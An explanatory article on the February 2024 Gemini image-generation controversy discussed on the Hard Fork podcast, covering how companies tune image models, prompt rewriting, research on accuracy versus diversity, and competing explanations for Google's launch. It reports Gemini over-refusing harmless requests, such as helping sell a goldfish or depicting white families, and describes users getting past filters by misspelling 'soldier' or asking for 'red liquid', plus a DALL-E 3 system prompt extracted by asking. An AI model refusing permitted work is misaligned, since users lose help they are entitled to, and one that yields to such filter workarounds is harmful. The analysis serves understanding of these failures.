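# Hard Fork's "Gemini's Culture War" episode (March 2024) and the dispute over how companies tune AI models

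## The episode and the events it discussed

Hard Fork is a weekly technology podcast that The New York Times launched in October 2022, hosted by the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. The first part of its March 1, 2024 episode was about Gemini, Google's AI chatbot. Eight days earlier, Google had stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after users showed that requests for Vikings, popes or Nazi-era German soldiers could produce pictures of people of color. Critics called the chatbot "woke", a word that once meant alert to racial injustice and that opponents now use for what they see as excessive concern about it. The dispute was about both this faulty product and how far any company should shape what its AI models write and draw.

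Roose was a technology columnist at the Times. Newton had reported for The Verge before starting the newsletter Platformer, and had never worked at the Times. Roose recounts in *Leaving The Times* that the two first pitched a three-host show about cryptocurrency, meme stocks and similar topics, which the Times turned down. They got their chance when Kara Swisher gave up a Times podcast and left its feed vacant. ChatGPT came out soon after their debut, and the show became almost entirely about AI. In June 2026, Roose announced that the hosts would leave the Times in August (Roush, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*, 2026). NPR has taken on their new show, *Machine Gods* (NPR, 2026).

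Hard Fork's *Gemini's Culture War + Kara Swisher Burns Us* runs 89 minutes and has three parts. The hosts describe the Gemini part in two sentences of the published description. They write that Google removed the ability to generate images of people, and that they will talk about why and about "the brewing culture war over artificial intelligence". Both listed guests belong to the other parts, so Roose and Newton evidently discussed Gemini by themselves. For further reading on it they recommend one article, Albergotti's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024), from the news site Semafor. This account is based on the description, the reading list, and what the hosts said or wrote elsewhere, which is cited with the place and date. It does not draw on the recording or a transcript.

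In the second part, Swisher talks about her memoir, *Burn Book*. In the third, Daphne Keller, who directs Stanford's program on platform regulation, discusses two cases the Supreme Court had heard that Monday, over Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies remove or demote users' posts. On July 1, 2024, the Court threw out both appeals courts' judgments and sent the cases back because neither court had examined the full range of the laws' applications, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The majority added that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it selects and orders posts in its main feed, and that a state may not interfere "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". In the *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), issued that June, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida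 thought the Florida law rather clearly aimed at particular viewpoints but still sent the case to trial. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) blames the Supreme Court's ruling for that outcome.

### Chatbots, prompts and tuning

A chatbot is a program that answers typed requests, called prompts, in ordinary language. It generates its answers with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text. A prompt may ask a question or request a draft of a letter, and from February 2024 Gemini users could also ask for pictures.

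Gemini used a separate model, Imagen 2, to make pictures. Imagen 2 is an image generator, which turns a written description into a picture. Someone who asked Gemini for a picture was therefore using two models through one chat window.

Nearly every prompt for a picture leaves details open. A user who asks for "a nurse in a hospital corridor" has not specified the nurse's age, sex or skin color, but the picture has to show all three. The image generator fills in these details based on patterns it learned in training or on steps the company took to change those patterns, and the user usually can't tell which.

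Tuning is any step a company takes to shape a model's behavior after its first training, which gives the model its general ability to write or draw. Tuning makes the model fit to sell, for instance by getting it to refuse requests for violent or sexually explicit pictures. Reporters on the Gemini story often wrote "fine-tuning" instead, as Michigan Public (2024) did in describing Google's error. Engineers tend to use that word for only one kind of tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples. Google used only the broader word in its public explanation, which leaves open the step at which the fault arose.

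### From the launch to the pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, at the beginning of February 2024, about three weeks before it withdrew the chatbot's ability to generate images of people. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on February 8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024), two weeks before the withdrawal.

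In the third week of the month, users began posting screenshots on social media. The most widely shared pictures showed Nazis, America's Founding Fathers and the Pope as people of color. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* collects examples. Albergotti adds Vikings to the list, along with a separate complaint that in some cases Gemini would not depict white people at all. A user who is refused a picture of a white family may well feel more insulted than one who gets an inaccurate picture, such as a pope of the wrong sex or color.

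The images of German soldiers became the most notorious example. According to Engadget, an X user asked for a German soldier of 1943 and deliberately misspelled "soldier" to get past a filter that would otherwise have blocked Nazi images. The results appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform. Because the user was trying to break the product, the images are poor evidence of what ordinary users came across. Asking for a pope, by contrast, takes no such trick. The misspelling explains why Gemini produced a picture at all, but not the soldiers' race, which the prompt had left open.

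Screenshots are easy to fake, and the Associated Press report that Quartz carried cautiously described them as scenes that users "say it generated". But on Wednesday, February 21, Google acknowledged on X that Gemini was "offering inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised to improve such depictions immediately. Tom's Guide reproduced the statement in *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024).

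On the same Wednesday, Roose and Newton were recording an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division. Judging by the description of Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on the Path From Chatbots to A.G.I.*, most of the conversation concerned Google's latest models, the existential risks of AI, and when to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do whatever a human mind can. The hosts also asked about the pictures. Hassabis replied, in substance, that the tool should do what the user wants and that its behavior here had been dumb. That standard is simple, but it gives little help when the user hasn't said what the people in the picture should look like. Hassabis was also speaking before Google had publicly explained the cause. Google suspended the feature before the interview came out, and the hosts had to add a note saying so.

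On Thursday, February 22, Google announced on X that it would "pause the image generation of people" and release an improved version soon. By then the complaints were partly political, and Morris, in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024), named Elon Musk among the critics calling Google "woke".

### Google's explanation and the memo of February 27

Google explained the failure on Friday, February 23, in a blog post by Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Raghavan apologized and said that tuning meant to show a range of people had misfired and that the model had become more cautious than Google intended. Raghavan stressed that Gemini was a separate product from Google Search and from the company's underlying AI models. Raghavan said pictures of people would return after "extensive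 testing" but gave no date, and would not promise that Gemini would never again produce something embarrassing or offensive.

Raghavan's post dealt almost entirely with pictures, but Gemini's written answers had begun to cause trouble too. Albergotti cites a response that equated Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Conservatives in particular took answers like this as further proof of a slant, while Albergotti doubted that anyone at Google had wanted Gemini to find the two men morally equivalent. Either way, the post's explanation about showing a range of people in pictures does not account for the written comparison. The closest it comes is a general warning that Gemini may be unreliable on current events and "hot-button topics", with the advice to use Google Search for those.

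On Monday, February 26, after Google had given an official explanation, Hassabis spoke at the Mobile World Congress, a telecommunications trade fair in Barcelona. Mobile World Live reported him as saying that the feature was "well-intended" and designed with the breadth of Google's users in mind, but that Google had applied it "too bluntly" to historical figures. NBC Boston quotes him as saying that the product was not "working the way we intended". Hassabis also gave a timetable, which Raghavan had not done. According to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024), Google hoped to have pictures of people back within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks".

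Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to the staff on the evening of Tuesday, February 27. Google confirmed the memo, and Albergotti's article, which Hard Fork recommends, prints it in full. Pichai went further than Raghavan had in two respects. He addressed "problematic text and image responses", officially acknowledging that the written answers were also part of the problem. He also conceded that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". Raghavan had called the pictures inaccurate, offensive, embarrassing and wrong, but had not used the word "bias". Pichai did not say whom the bias was against or what it favored. His admission also does not imply that anyone intended the bias, since bad engineering can bias a model's answers as easily as somebody's politics can.

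In the memo, Pichai promised structural changes, revised rules for products, a better launch procedure, "robust evals and red-teaming" and technical recommendations. Evals are organized tests in which a company gives a model many prompts and scores the results. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke bad output, much as the X user who misspelled "soldier" had done. Several of these measures concern how Google checks and releases products, which suggests Pichai did not think the fault lay only in one technical setting. But he did not explain what the structural changes would be or name anyone as responsible for the launch.

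Pichai said that teams had been "working around the clock" and already saw substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts, but he gave no figures. He called Google's mission of organizing the world's information "sacrosanct" and held its new AI products to the same standard of helpful, accurate and unbiased information as its older ones. He also encouraged staff by pointing to recent technical work, such as a model that could take in far longer documents than before.

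The Hard Fork episode came out three days later, on Friday, March 1. Roose and Newton could therefore draw on Google's explanation and its chief executive's admission, both of which came after they questioned Hassabis.

Roose brought the subject to a wider audience on March 7, as the guest on The Daily, the Times's daily news podcast. The producers of that episode, *The Miseducation of Google's A.I.*, listed the Hard Fork episode as background, along with an Opinion piece on whether to fear "the woke A.I." The Hard Fork description had said that Roose and Newton would discuss why Google removed the feature, and a culture war over AI, but not what the two sides disagreed about. The Daily's producers described a debate over whether social values should guide AI at all "and if so, whose values they should be". Google could fix every fault that Raghavan and Pichai had admitted without settling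 that debate, because somebody would still have to decide what the nurse looks like when a prompt asks only for a nurse in a corridor.

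## How companies tune a model, and what went wrong in Gemini

A company can influence how a model depicts a nurse at five points: the training data, the ratings people give the model's answers, the system prompt, the wording that reaches the image generator, and the filters on requests and results. Changes at each point can fix only some faults.

### Five places to shape the output

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. If most of the pictures captioned "nurse" show young white women, it will tend to draw young white women when asked for a nurse. A company can buy better pictures. Newton reported in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* that Adobe paid photographers in 2023 for thousands of photos to train its generator Firefly. Better data removes the cause of a stereotype, but it is expensive and comes too late for a model that is already trained. Removing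 pictures from the training data can also backfire. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety report on its image generator, explains that filters against sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones.

In human feedback training, people rate or compare answers, and the company adjusts the model toward the kind they prefer. This works for qualities that a rater can see in a single answer, such as rudeness or dangerous advice. Stereotypes are harder to catch because they only appear across many pictures, and a rater who sees one picture of a white nurse has no reason to object. The method also teaches habits rather than exact rules, so a model rewarded for refusing ugly requests may begin to refuse requests that merely resemble them, which is called over-refusal.

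The system prompt is much easier to change, because a company can edit it without retraining the model. It consists of standing instructions that the language model reads before the user's request. But the model has to interpret those instructions, and an instruction written with office workers in mind also applies to requests for medieval kings.

In prompt rewriting, the language model expands the user's few words into a fuller description before passing it to the image generator. Companies would have reason to do this even if nobody cared about stereotypes, because image generators do better with detailed descriptions. Rewriting can specify anything the user left open, including a person's ethnicity. It doesn't make the image generator better at drawing things it draws badly, and the new prompt may not match what the user meant.

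Companies can filter both the requests users make and the pictures a model produces. DALL-E 3 screened requests with lists of blocked words and a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, and screened finished pictures with more classifiers. Filters suit things a company never wants, such as pornography, but users can often get around them by choosing other words. OpenAI gives the example of asking for "red liquid" instead of blood, and misspelling "soldier" worked in Gemini. Filters also miss whatever the company has not thought to forbid. In *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Nano Banana Pro, which Google had released in November 2025, to illustrate 30 false claims, and it illustrated all of them. *Google Earth’s AI misadventure lasted only a day* (Sarwar, 2026) recounts how Google put its Nano Banana image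 model into Google Earth in the summer of 2026 and withdrew it after a day. Google promised stronger guardrails there too, but a filter can only block a picture, not make a set of nurses more varied or a soldier more accurate.

### Default bias and the remedy in DALL-E 3

Rewriting users' prompts offered a quick remedy for default bias, the tendency of an untuned image generator to repeat the stereotypes in its training data when a prompt leaves details open. Phan, in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, cites a study in which DALL-E 2, OpenAI's previous generator, drew white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "African" or "Asian" to prompts. The people in DALL-E 3's early trial pictures were mostly white, young and female. Both models therefore defaulted to white people, though the switch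 from men to women may mean little because the prompts were different.

When DALL-E 3 came out as part of ChatGPT, Newton noticed that the chatbot was adding gender and racial variety to his prompts. He gives a second reason for doing this, apart from the training data. A chatbot usually has no information about who the user is or what kind of people they expect to see, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits them.

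ChatGPT's language model wrote the descriptions for DALL-E 3, following instructions in its system prompt that users could read by asking for them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* judged the text genuine because different accounts got the same one. The prompt required the model to specify gender and race "in an unbiased way" in areas with a history of bias, such as professions. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* quotes a version that lists six possible descents and requires "EQUAL probability" for each. The list contains both "Caucasian" and "White", so following it exactly would have produced white people twice as often as any other group. The same instructions required the model to leave the origins of fictional characters unchanged. Depictions of real history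 need a similar exception.

OpenAI warned in its report that automatic rewriting may alter the meaning of a prompt, carry biases of its own and go against what the user wants. Early versions sometimes put people into scenes that had none. OpenAI also scored several set-ups on how well the rewritten prompts matched the behavior it was aiming for. The original system prompt scored 60.8 and a tuned one 64.0, while a second round of rewriting by another language model raised the score to as much as 77.1. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience, although it knew how to build one that scored higher. Google launched its own picture feature four months later.

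### One request through Gemini

Suppose a user types "a German soldier in 1943". Gemini's language model reads the system prompt and the request, then either declines or writes a description for Imagen 2. The description may include details the user never mentioned, such as "a South Asian man". Imagen 2 generates pictures from the description, filters check them, and the user sees the pictures but usually not the description.

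Imagen 2 worked correctly in this sequence, since its prompt specified a South Asian soldier and it drew one. The language model could probably have described the German army of 1943 correctly if asked, but a rule to vary people's ethnicity doesn't make the model use that information.

The evidence that Gemini worked this way is good but incomplete. Newton reported the rewriting as fact, and according to a note in Platformer, Hassabis was going to explain on Hard Fork why Gemini did it. Phan thought the pictures strongly suggested it but said nobody could be certain. Raghavan did not mention rewriting. The wording "a South Asian man" is a guess.

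Raghavan explained that Google tuned the model for variety because users who ask for football players, or for someone walking a dog, probably don't want people of only one ethnicity. But users who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get just that. He wrote that the tuning had failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range. Neither "pope" nor "Viking" names an ethnicity, so a rule triggered only by missing details will apply to them as it does to "football player".

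The other fault was over-refusal. Gemini had begun to treat some harmless prompts as sensitive and reject them. Raghavan said this had happened "over time" but didn't say what caused it. Human feedback training, stricter filters, or a few added lines in the system prompt can all have this effect. Newton, writing before Google's explanation, had also blamed prompt rewriting for the refusals. Raghavan's account is more plausible, since extra words in a prompt don't by themselves make a model decline it.

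The two faults made each other worse for users. Someone who asked for a Viking family might get no white Vikings, and might then be refused when they asked for white ones. People outside Google would find it hard to distinguish this from a political decision.

### Why random variety fails so often

A simple rule can easily go wrong. Suppose a chatbot makes four pictures for each request and assigns each one an ethnic group at random from five equally likely groups. If a user asks for people from a time and place where only one of those groups fits, each picture has a one-in-five chance of being accurate. The chance that all four are accurate is (1/5)^4, or 0.16%, and the chance that none are is (4/5)^4, or about 41%.

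Under this rule, 998 users in 1,000 would get at least one wrong picture, and about 410 would get only wrong pictures. Users could therefore complain that Gemini "never" showed white people in some historical setting even if it had no rule against showing them. Mixed sets would also be common. Phan reproduces one for the King of England, with a middle-aged white man, an illustration of Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man.

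The same rule works as intended for the nurse in the corridor. The chance that all four nurses belong to the same group is 1 in 125, so a tester who tried only occupations would have seen the rule succeed.

### Measuring accuracy against variety

Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Newton that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. Researchers soon began to measure it. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a test built from 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 for race and 156 for gender. A language model used Wikipedia to label each group's make-up, and two people who checked a sample found about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and an older open model, Stable Diffusion 2, for pictures of each group, with and without an added phrase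 asking for diversity. Software identified the race and gender of every face. The researchers also wanted to test Gemini, but Google had turned off its ability to generate pictures of people.

These are the results for race in DALL-E 3, with the added phrase "from diverse racial groups":

| Prompt | Right about the largest group | Right about which groups were present |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.4% | 64.9% |
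| With the diversity phrase | 72.3% | 56.6% |
| Phrase, plus an instruction to think step by step | 77.9% | 64.8% |
| Phrase, plus facts looked up in Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% |

The phrase requesting diversity reduced accuracy on which groups were present by about eight points, compared with three to five points for Stable Diffusion. The plain prompt also did poorly, so omitting the phrase doesn't ensure historical accuracy. Looking up the facts first gave better results than the plain prompt, even with the request for diversity included. Reasoning without looking anything up was less reliable. In some cases the language model correctly identified an event's participants as all men, then produced a plan for adding women anyway.

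Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, took the Gemini pictures as their starting point and proved that accuracy and even variety must trade off. Suppose that a model chooses among k groups, that one answer is correct for each request, and that the model is right in a share a of cases. Score the evenness of its answers from 0, when it always gives the same group, to 1, when it gives all groups equally often. The evenness score can then be no higher than

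−[(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a] / log k.

With five groups, a model that chooses at random is right 20% of the time and can score a perfect 1. The highest possible score falls to 0.29 at 90% accuracy and to 0 at 100%.

The proof is sound, but it covers only a single set of requests, so a company can still handle requests about soldiers and nurses differently. Huang and colleagues themselves test accuracy on questions with a factual answer and fairness on questions without one. The trade-off does the most harm when a system can't tell the two kinds of request apart, as seems to have happened in Gemini.

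Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues tested whether image generators can make that distinction in *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025). They made 100 pictures for each of 60 prompts. Twenty prompts left gender and race open ("farmer", "CEO"), 20 implied a gender ("pope") and 20 implied a race ("samurai"). Nearly all the generators rarely showed people who didn't fit the prompt, but most showed too little variety where the prompt allowed it. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, as it produced more variety both where it fit the prompt and where it didn't. Most generators in 2025 therefore had the lack of variety that Google had tried to avoid in 2024, rather than the misplaced variety it ended up with.

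Friedrich and colleagues also compared remedies on one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering images toward random genders and races added variety where it didn't belong. The most accurate and most varied images came from having a language model first identify which details the prompt left open, then add suitable ones to it. This is prompt rewriting, the technique that probably produced Gemini's soldiers, with one extra check. The test is small, and its results depend on the researchers' decisions about who can be a samurai or an emperor.

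The right answer is often harder to establish for other historical pictures than for pictures of popes. *Synthetic History* (2025), which studies generated pictures of everyday activities in past periods, found no factual record broad enough to compare them with and used a language model's estimates instead. An image generator's accuracy on such a test therefore partly measures how closely it agrees with another model.

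### The return of the feature and later models

Hassabis had hoped to restore pictures of people within weeks, but it took six months. Google announced their return on August 28, 2024, with a new image generator, Imagen 3, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* explains that the feature would go first to paying subscribers, in English, over the following days. Google still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors. It credited technical improvements, better test sets and more red-teaming, but did not say how Gemini now determined when to vary the people in a picture.

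In March 2025, OpenAI changed the design by building image generation into its language model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says that the model can apply all its knowledge when generating images. Google's Nano Banana models are similar, and Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes them as built on Gemini. Such models don't need to pass a description to a separate generator with less knowledge of history. That should help with prompts for German soldiers, but it does little for a prompt like "a person", where there is no fact to look up.

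Default bias has persisted. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 3,200 pictures from four prompts such as "a person" and "someone", half with Nano Banana and half with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Software classified 95.9% of Nano Banana's 1,600 people as white, 93.7% as women, and none as Black or Asian. It classified 96.9% of GPT Image 1.5's people as white and 70.6% as men. The software may have overcounted white people, since a separate measurement of skin tone found a fair number of medium tones in Nano Banana's pictures. Balestri used the models through the companies' interfaces for programmers, so the results don't show what the Gemini app might add to a user's prompt.

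Nano Banana Pro had a more elaborate default. In December 2025, The Guardian's *Google’s AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised ‘white saviour’ visuals* reported on tests with the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa". The prompt didn't specify the volunteer's race or sex, yet over tens of attempts, all but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often in front of grass-roofed huts. The tool sometimes added the logos of real charities. The tests used only one prompt, which was not chosen at random, but the results were too consistent to be chance.

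Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared pictures with the U.S. census. They gave three generators 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and made 100 pictures for each. Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew too many white people and too few Black people. For every prompt where the real Black share was above 5%, the share in its pictures was lower. About 31 of every 100 pictures would have had to show someone of a different group to match the census. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was further off, at 45, yet it drew the widest range of skin tones. The researchers classified the faces with a Gemini model, which was unreliable for Hispanic people.

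Mucher and colleagues do not assume that generated images should match the census. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, so a generator that matched the profession would draw about one Black lawyer in every 20. A school might reasonably want its pupils to see that proportion, or a different one.

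## Three explanations of why Google released it

A rule that varies people's ethnicity without checking the historical period would explain the images of German soldiers. It doesn't explain why Google, with more money and experience than almost any other company in the field, released a product with such a rule. Commentators blamed haste, political conviction inside the company, or fear of bad press. These explanations overlap, and one prominent critic switched from blaming fear to blaming conviction within a week.

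### Haste

Albergotti argued that the controversy "isn't really about bias". In his view, Google had tried to make Gemini less biased and had bungled the guardrails on a sound model, a fixable problem that any company building AI for consumers could face. He thought the affair mainly showed how fast Google was moving. It had slowed down as large companies do, until the AI race forced it to speed up again. Willner suspected something similar, telling Newton in Platformer that the people doing this work at Google "probably weren't given resources" to do it correctly in the time they had.

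Google had become less cautious. In 2022 the researchers who developed Imagen decided against even a public demo, partly because of concerns about bias, according to the Associated Press report in WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. The pressure to release such products grew after ChatGPT came out. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an unnamed source describes a "code red" meeting after which executives took shortcuts. Reviewers who had once asked how a model might affect users now asked what risk it posed to the business. The copy of the report in Mammoth Times adds that some reviewers didn't understand the technology, and that managers who wanted credit for a launch shortened the timetable.

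Google co-founder Sergey Brin also blamed poor preparation. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he told an audience in San Francisco, "mostly due to not thorough testing". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, also reports Brin's estimate that Gemini was already at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered. Such quick progress would suggest a fault in a layer that engineers could easily change, although Google chose the test cases and took until August to bring back pictures of people.

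### Conviction

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, made the best-known case for political conviction. He compared Google to Microsoft, whose employees celebrated a new phone system by parading mock hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry. Thompson thought years of monopoly profits had kept Microsoft's staff from noticing how far behind they were. He thought Google's search monopoly had similarly let its employees come to believe they had "the obligation to tell users what they ought to believe". He wanted Google to remove the employees who were using the company to advance a political program, and the managers who had let them, including Pichai.

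Thompson doesn't claim that everyone at Google shares these politics. He writes that the kindest assumption about its managers is that they want to build products "and not be yelled at". Fear is therefore part of his explanation, which depends on both a committed group of employees and managers too timid to stop them.

The statistician Nate Silver, whom Thompson quotes, wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". Silver considered a request for Vikings or hockey players an ordinary use of the product, and wondered how Google could have approved something so predictable. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, went further in *The Cyberlaw Podcast* (Baker, 2024), calling the results "entirely deliberate" efforts to give users what Google thought they should want. He also saw a "unique combination of hubris and incompetence" in them.

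Some former employees agreed with Thompson about the culture. *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) reports their claims that Google put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of good products, and that engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes. But the article's most prominent source, Shaun Maguire, worked for Google's investment arm and left in 2019, and a spokesperson for that arm called his claims about its hiring baseless. The article also reports that 88% of Google employees' political donations in 2020 went to Democrats. This suggests that the staff leaned Democratic, but not that their politics determined what Gemini drew.

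### Fear of bad press

John Herrman, a columnist at New York magazine, thought Google had adjusted prompts "to avoid bad PR" and as a stopgap for biases that were hard to remove. The Week (2024) quotes him describing the dispute as one between "anti-woke culture warriors and a hypercautious tech giant". Newton agreed that Google had created one public-relations problem while trying to avoid another. He had seen similar caution where politics wasn't involved. ChatGPT had once refused to show him a picture it had made of a teddy bear, and chatbots avoided many basic questions about sexual health. Companies feared that the public or a court would hold them responsible for whatever their models produced.

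Thompson thought so too at first. On February 21, when the complaints were still about pictures, he wrote that the most generous interpretation was that Google was "scared of being criticized", and accused it of "abject timidity". He changed his mind after seeing Gemini's written answers, because he didn't think a timid company would express such opinions.

Forrest Brazeal, who had left Google the month before, defended the fear explanation in his newsletter Good Tech Things. He wrote that Google's employees bear no malice but "live in deathly fear of screwing up a good thing". He advised anyone puzzled by a decision at Google to ask, "Who are they afraid of today?" On this account, fear of falling behind made Google rush its products out, fear of seeming biased made it tune them heavily, and fear of mockery made it withdraw the pictures. The explanation has the advantage of also accounting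 for the haste, but it is hard to prove wrong because one can propose a new fear for every decision.

### The reply from AI ethics

Some critics blamed the field of AI ethics, which studies the harm AI systems may do and how to prevent it. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied in Time that Google had applied the field's methods badly. She argued that developers should first work out how people are likely to use or misuse a system, then look for likely errors in each case, especially errors that affect groups subject to discrimination. Mitchell thought Gemini's developers had largely succeeded at the second task, because they foresaw that an untuned model would show too many white people. But they had neglected the first. They needed a way to tell whether a user wanted a historical picture or a varied one, and whether a request was ambiguous or malicious.

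Mitchell suggested a reason for this uneven preparation. Google was already infamous for what she calls the Gorilla Incident, in which its photo software labeled Black people as gorillas, so a bias toward white people was "an easily foreseeable PR nightmare." Google had no similar history with mistakes about context. She also guessed that the people best at foreseeing how a model would be used had too little power at Google. Mitchell isn't a neutral witness, since Google fired her and her co-lead after they warned about the risks of language models. Her explanation is still more specific than most, and it combines fear of bad publicity with the "reckless speed" for which others had criticized Google.

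Phan defended the technical explanation more bluntly, arguing that the pictures came from a brittle fix and that commentators who saw a "woke conspiracy" in them were being paranoid. That is a fair answer to Baker but a weaker one to Thompson, whose argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, since employees who share an assumption can build it into a product without planning to.

### Did anyone intend the historical pictures?

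Google did intend its pictures to show a variety of people. In a post on X that Fortune (2024) reproduces, Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that Google designed the feature "to reflect our global user base" and "will continue to do this for open-ended prompts." But Google could want variety in pictures of people walking dogs without wanting it in pictures of the German army. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted inaccurate historical pictures, or refusals to depict any particular group. Silver's remark is compatible with that denial, since a model can follow an instruction exactly and still produce something the instruction's writer never thought of. Baker's charge of incompetence is hard to reconcile with his claim that the results were deliberate.

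*Google's Culture of Fear*, by Mike Solana, is the most detailed account from inside the company, and it supports the same explanation. Solana interviewed current employees in the week after Pichai's memo. He is openly contemptuous of Google's diversity programs, and his sources are anonymous, but some of them were close to the project. They said that Gemini passed each request for a picture to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained this model on examples that a third model wrote using a diversity statement several pages long. The rewriting model might turn "show me an auto mechanic" into several descriptions, including "an Asian auto mechanic in overalls laughing". Solana describes checks for self-harm, children and real people before and after the picture was made, but none for historical accuracy.

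If this is right, Google did not add the rewriting at the last minute. One person close to the system told Solana that "probably half of our engineering hours" went into it. That much work fits poorly with both Willner's guess about resources and the Fox source's complaint that executives had stopped caring about fairness. Solana's source and the Fox source may have seen different parts of a large company, since Solana found that teams there rarely knew what the others were doing. Conviction could explain so much work on variety, but so could fear of another scandal like the one over gorillas.

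Solana also reports that the team later decided its real mistake was generating Black and Asian Nazis, because they offended people of color, rather than leaving white people out of other pictures. To Solana, this shows how badly the team misunderstood its failure. The team's reaction also suggests that nobody had wanted the Nazi soldiers. The strong version of the conviction explanation, in which Google set out to rewrite history, has very little support. A weaker version remains plausible, in which the team cared so much about one kind of error that it paid little attention to the opposite kind.

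OpenAI's example counts against explanations based only on Google's culture. OpenAI had also rewritten prompts to vary the descent of people in images, and had launched with a setup that was not the best it had built. Thompson could answer that the politics he objects to are common throughout the industry, but then Google's search monopoly would explain much less.

### Would ordinary testing have found them?

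Silver was right that the fault was easy to find. If Gemini chose people's ethnicity more or less at random, a tester who typed "Vikings" once would almost certainly have noticed. In The Guardian's *‘We Definitely Messed Up’* (2024), experts also faulted the testing. But Raghavan said that the refusals had developed over time, so testers may not have seen them before the launch.

This weakens the simplest version of the haste explanation. Deadlines can keep a company from fixing a fault, but typing a few historical prompts takes minutes. Something besides lack of time must have kept testers from trying them, or kept their managers from acting on the results. Mitchell's explanation fits well, since testers who were looking for too many white people would have tried only prompts about occupations, where the rule worked.

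According to Solana's sources, however, people warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch, and the team understood that its system was making even harmless results worse. This conflicts with Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024), which argues that no one pointed out the problem because Google's culture discourages politically incorrect observations. It also makes Brin's explanation incomplete, because more testing would have helped little if managers ignored the results. An ignored warning could still fit any of the three explanations. The managers may have had a deadline, thought too much variety was a minor fault, or been afraid to be the ones who reduced it.

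Google's retreat helps a little more in choosing between the explanations. Brazeal argued that a company determined to rewrite history would be unlikely to admit the problem at once and switch the feature off. But people with strong convictions can also give way under pressure, so the retreat shows only that any convictions Google had weren't strong enough to withstand a week of ridicule. Ghosh, a bias researcher whom the Associated Press interviewed for the report in Quartz, found the speed of the reaction hard to reconcile with the large body of research showing that such models erase marginalized people. If the loudness of a complaint counted for more than the evidence behind it, that supports the explanation that Google acted out of fear.

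### Do the written answers have the same cause?

Thompson relied mainly on Gemini's text answers. He listed refusals to promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or help sell a goldfish. Gemini also called effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, a violent ideology, and answered that it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality rules had caused more harm. Thompson thought these answers showed a consistent viewpoint. Silver, who reproduced one of the disputed answers himself, called that viewpoint "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors".

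Prompt rewriting can't have produced these answers, because no image generator was involved. Solana's sources said the safety system for text differed somewhat from the one for images. Albergotti blamed guardrails for both, which is plausible for the refusals. Declining to help sell a goldfish looks like over-refusal and is hard to see as political. The same tendency could produce evasive comparisons, since a model that avoids judging controversial people may do so even when the judgment is easy.

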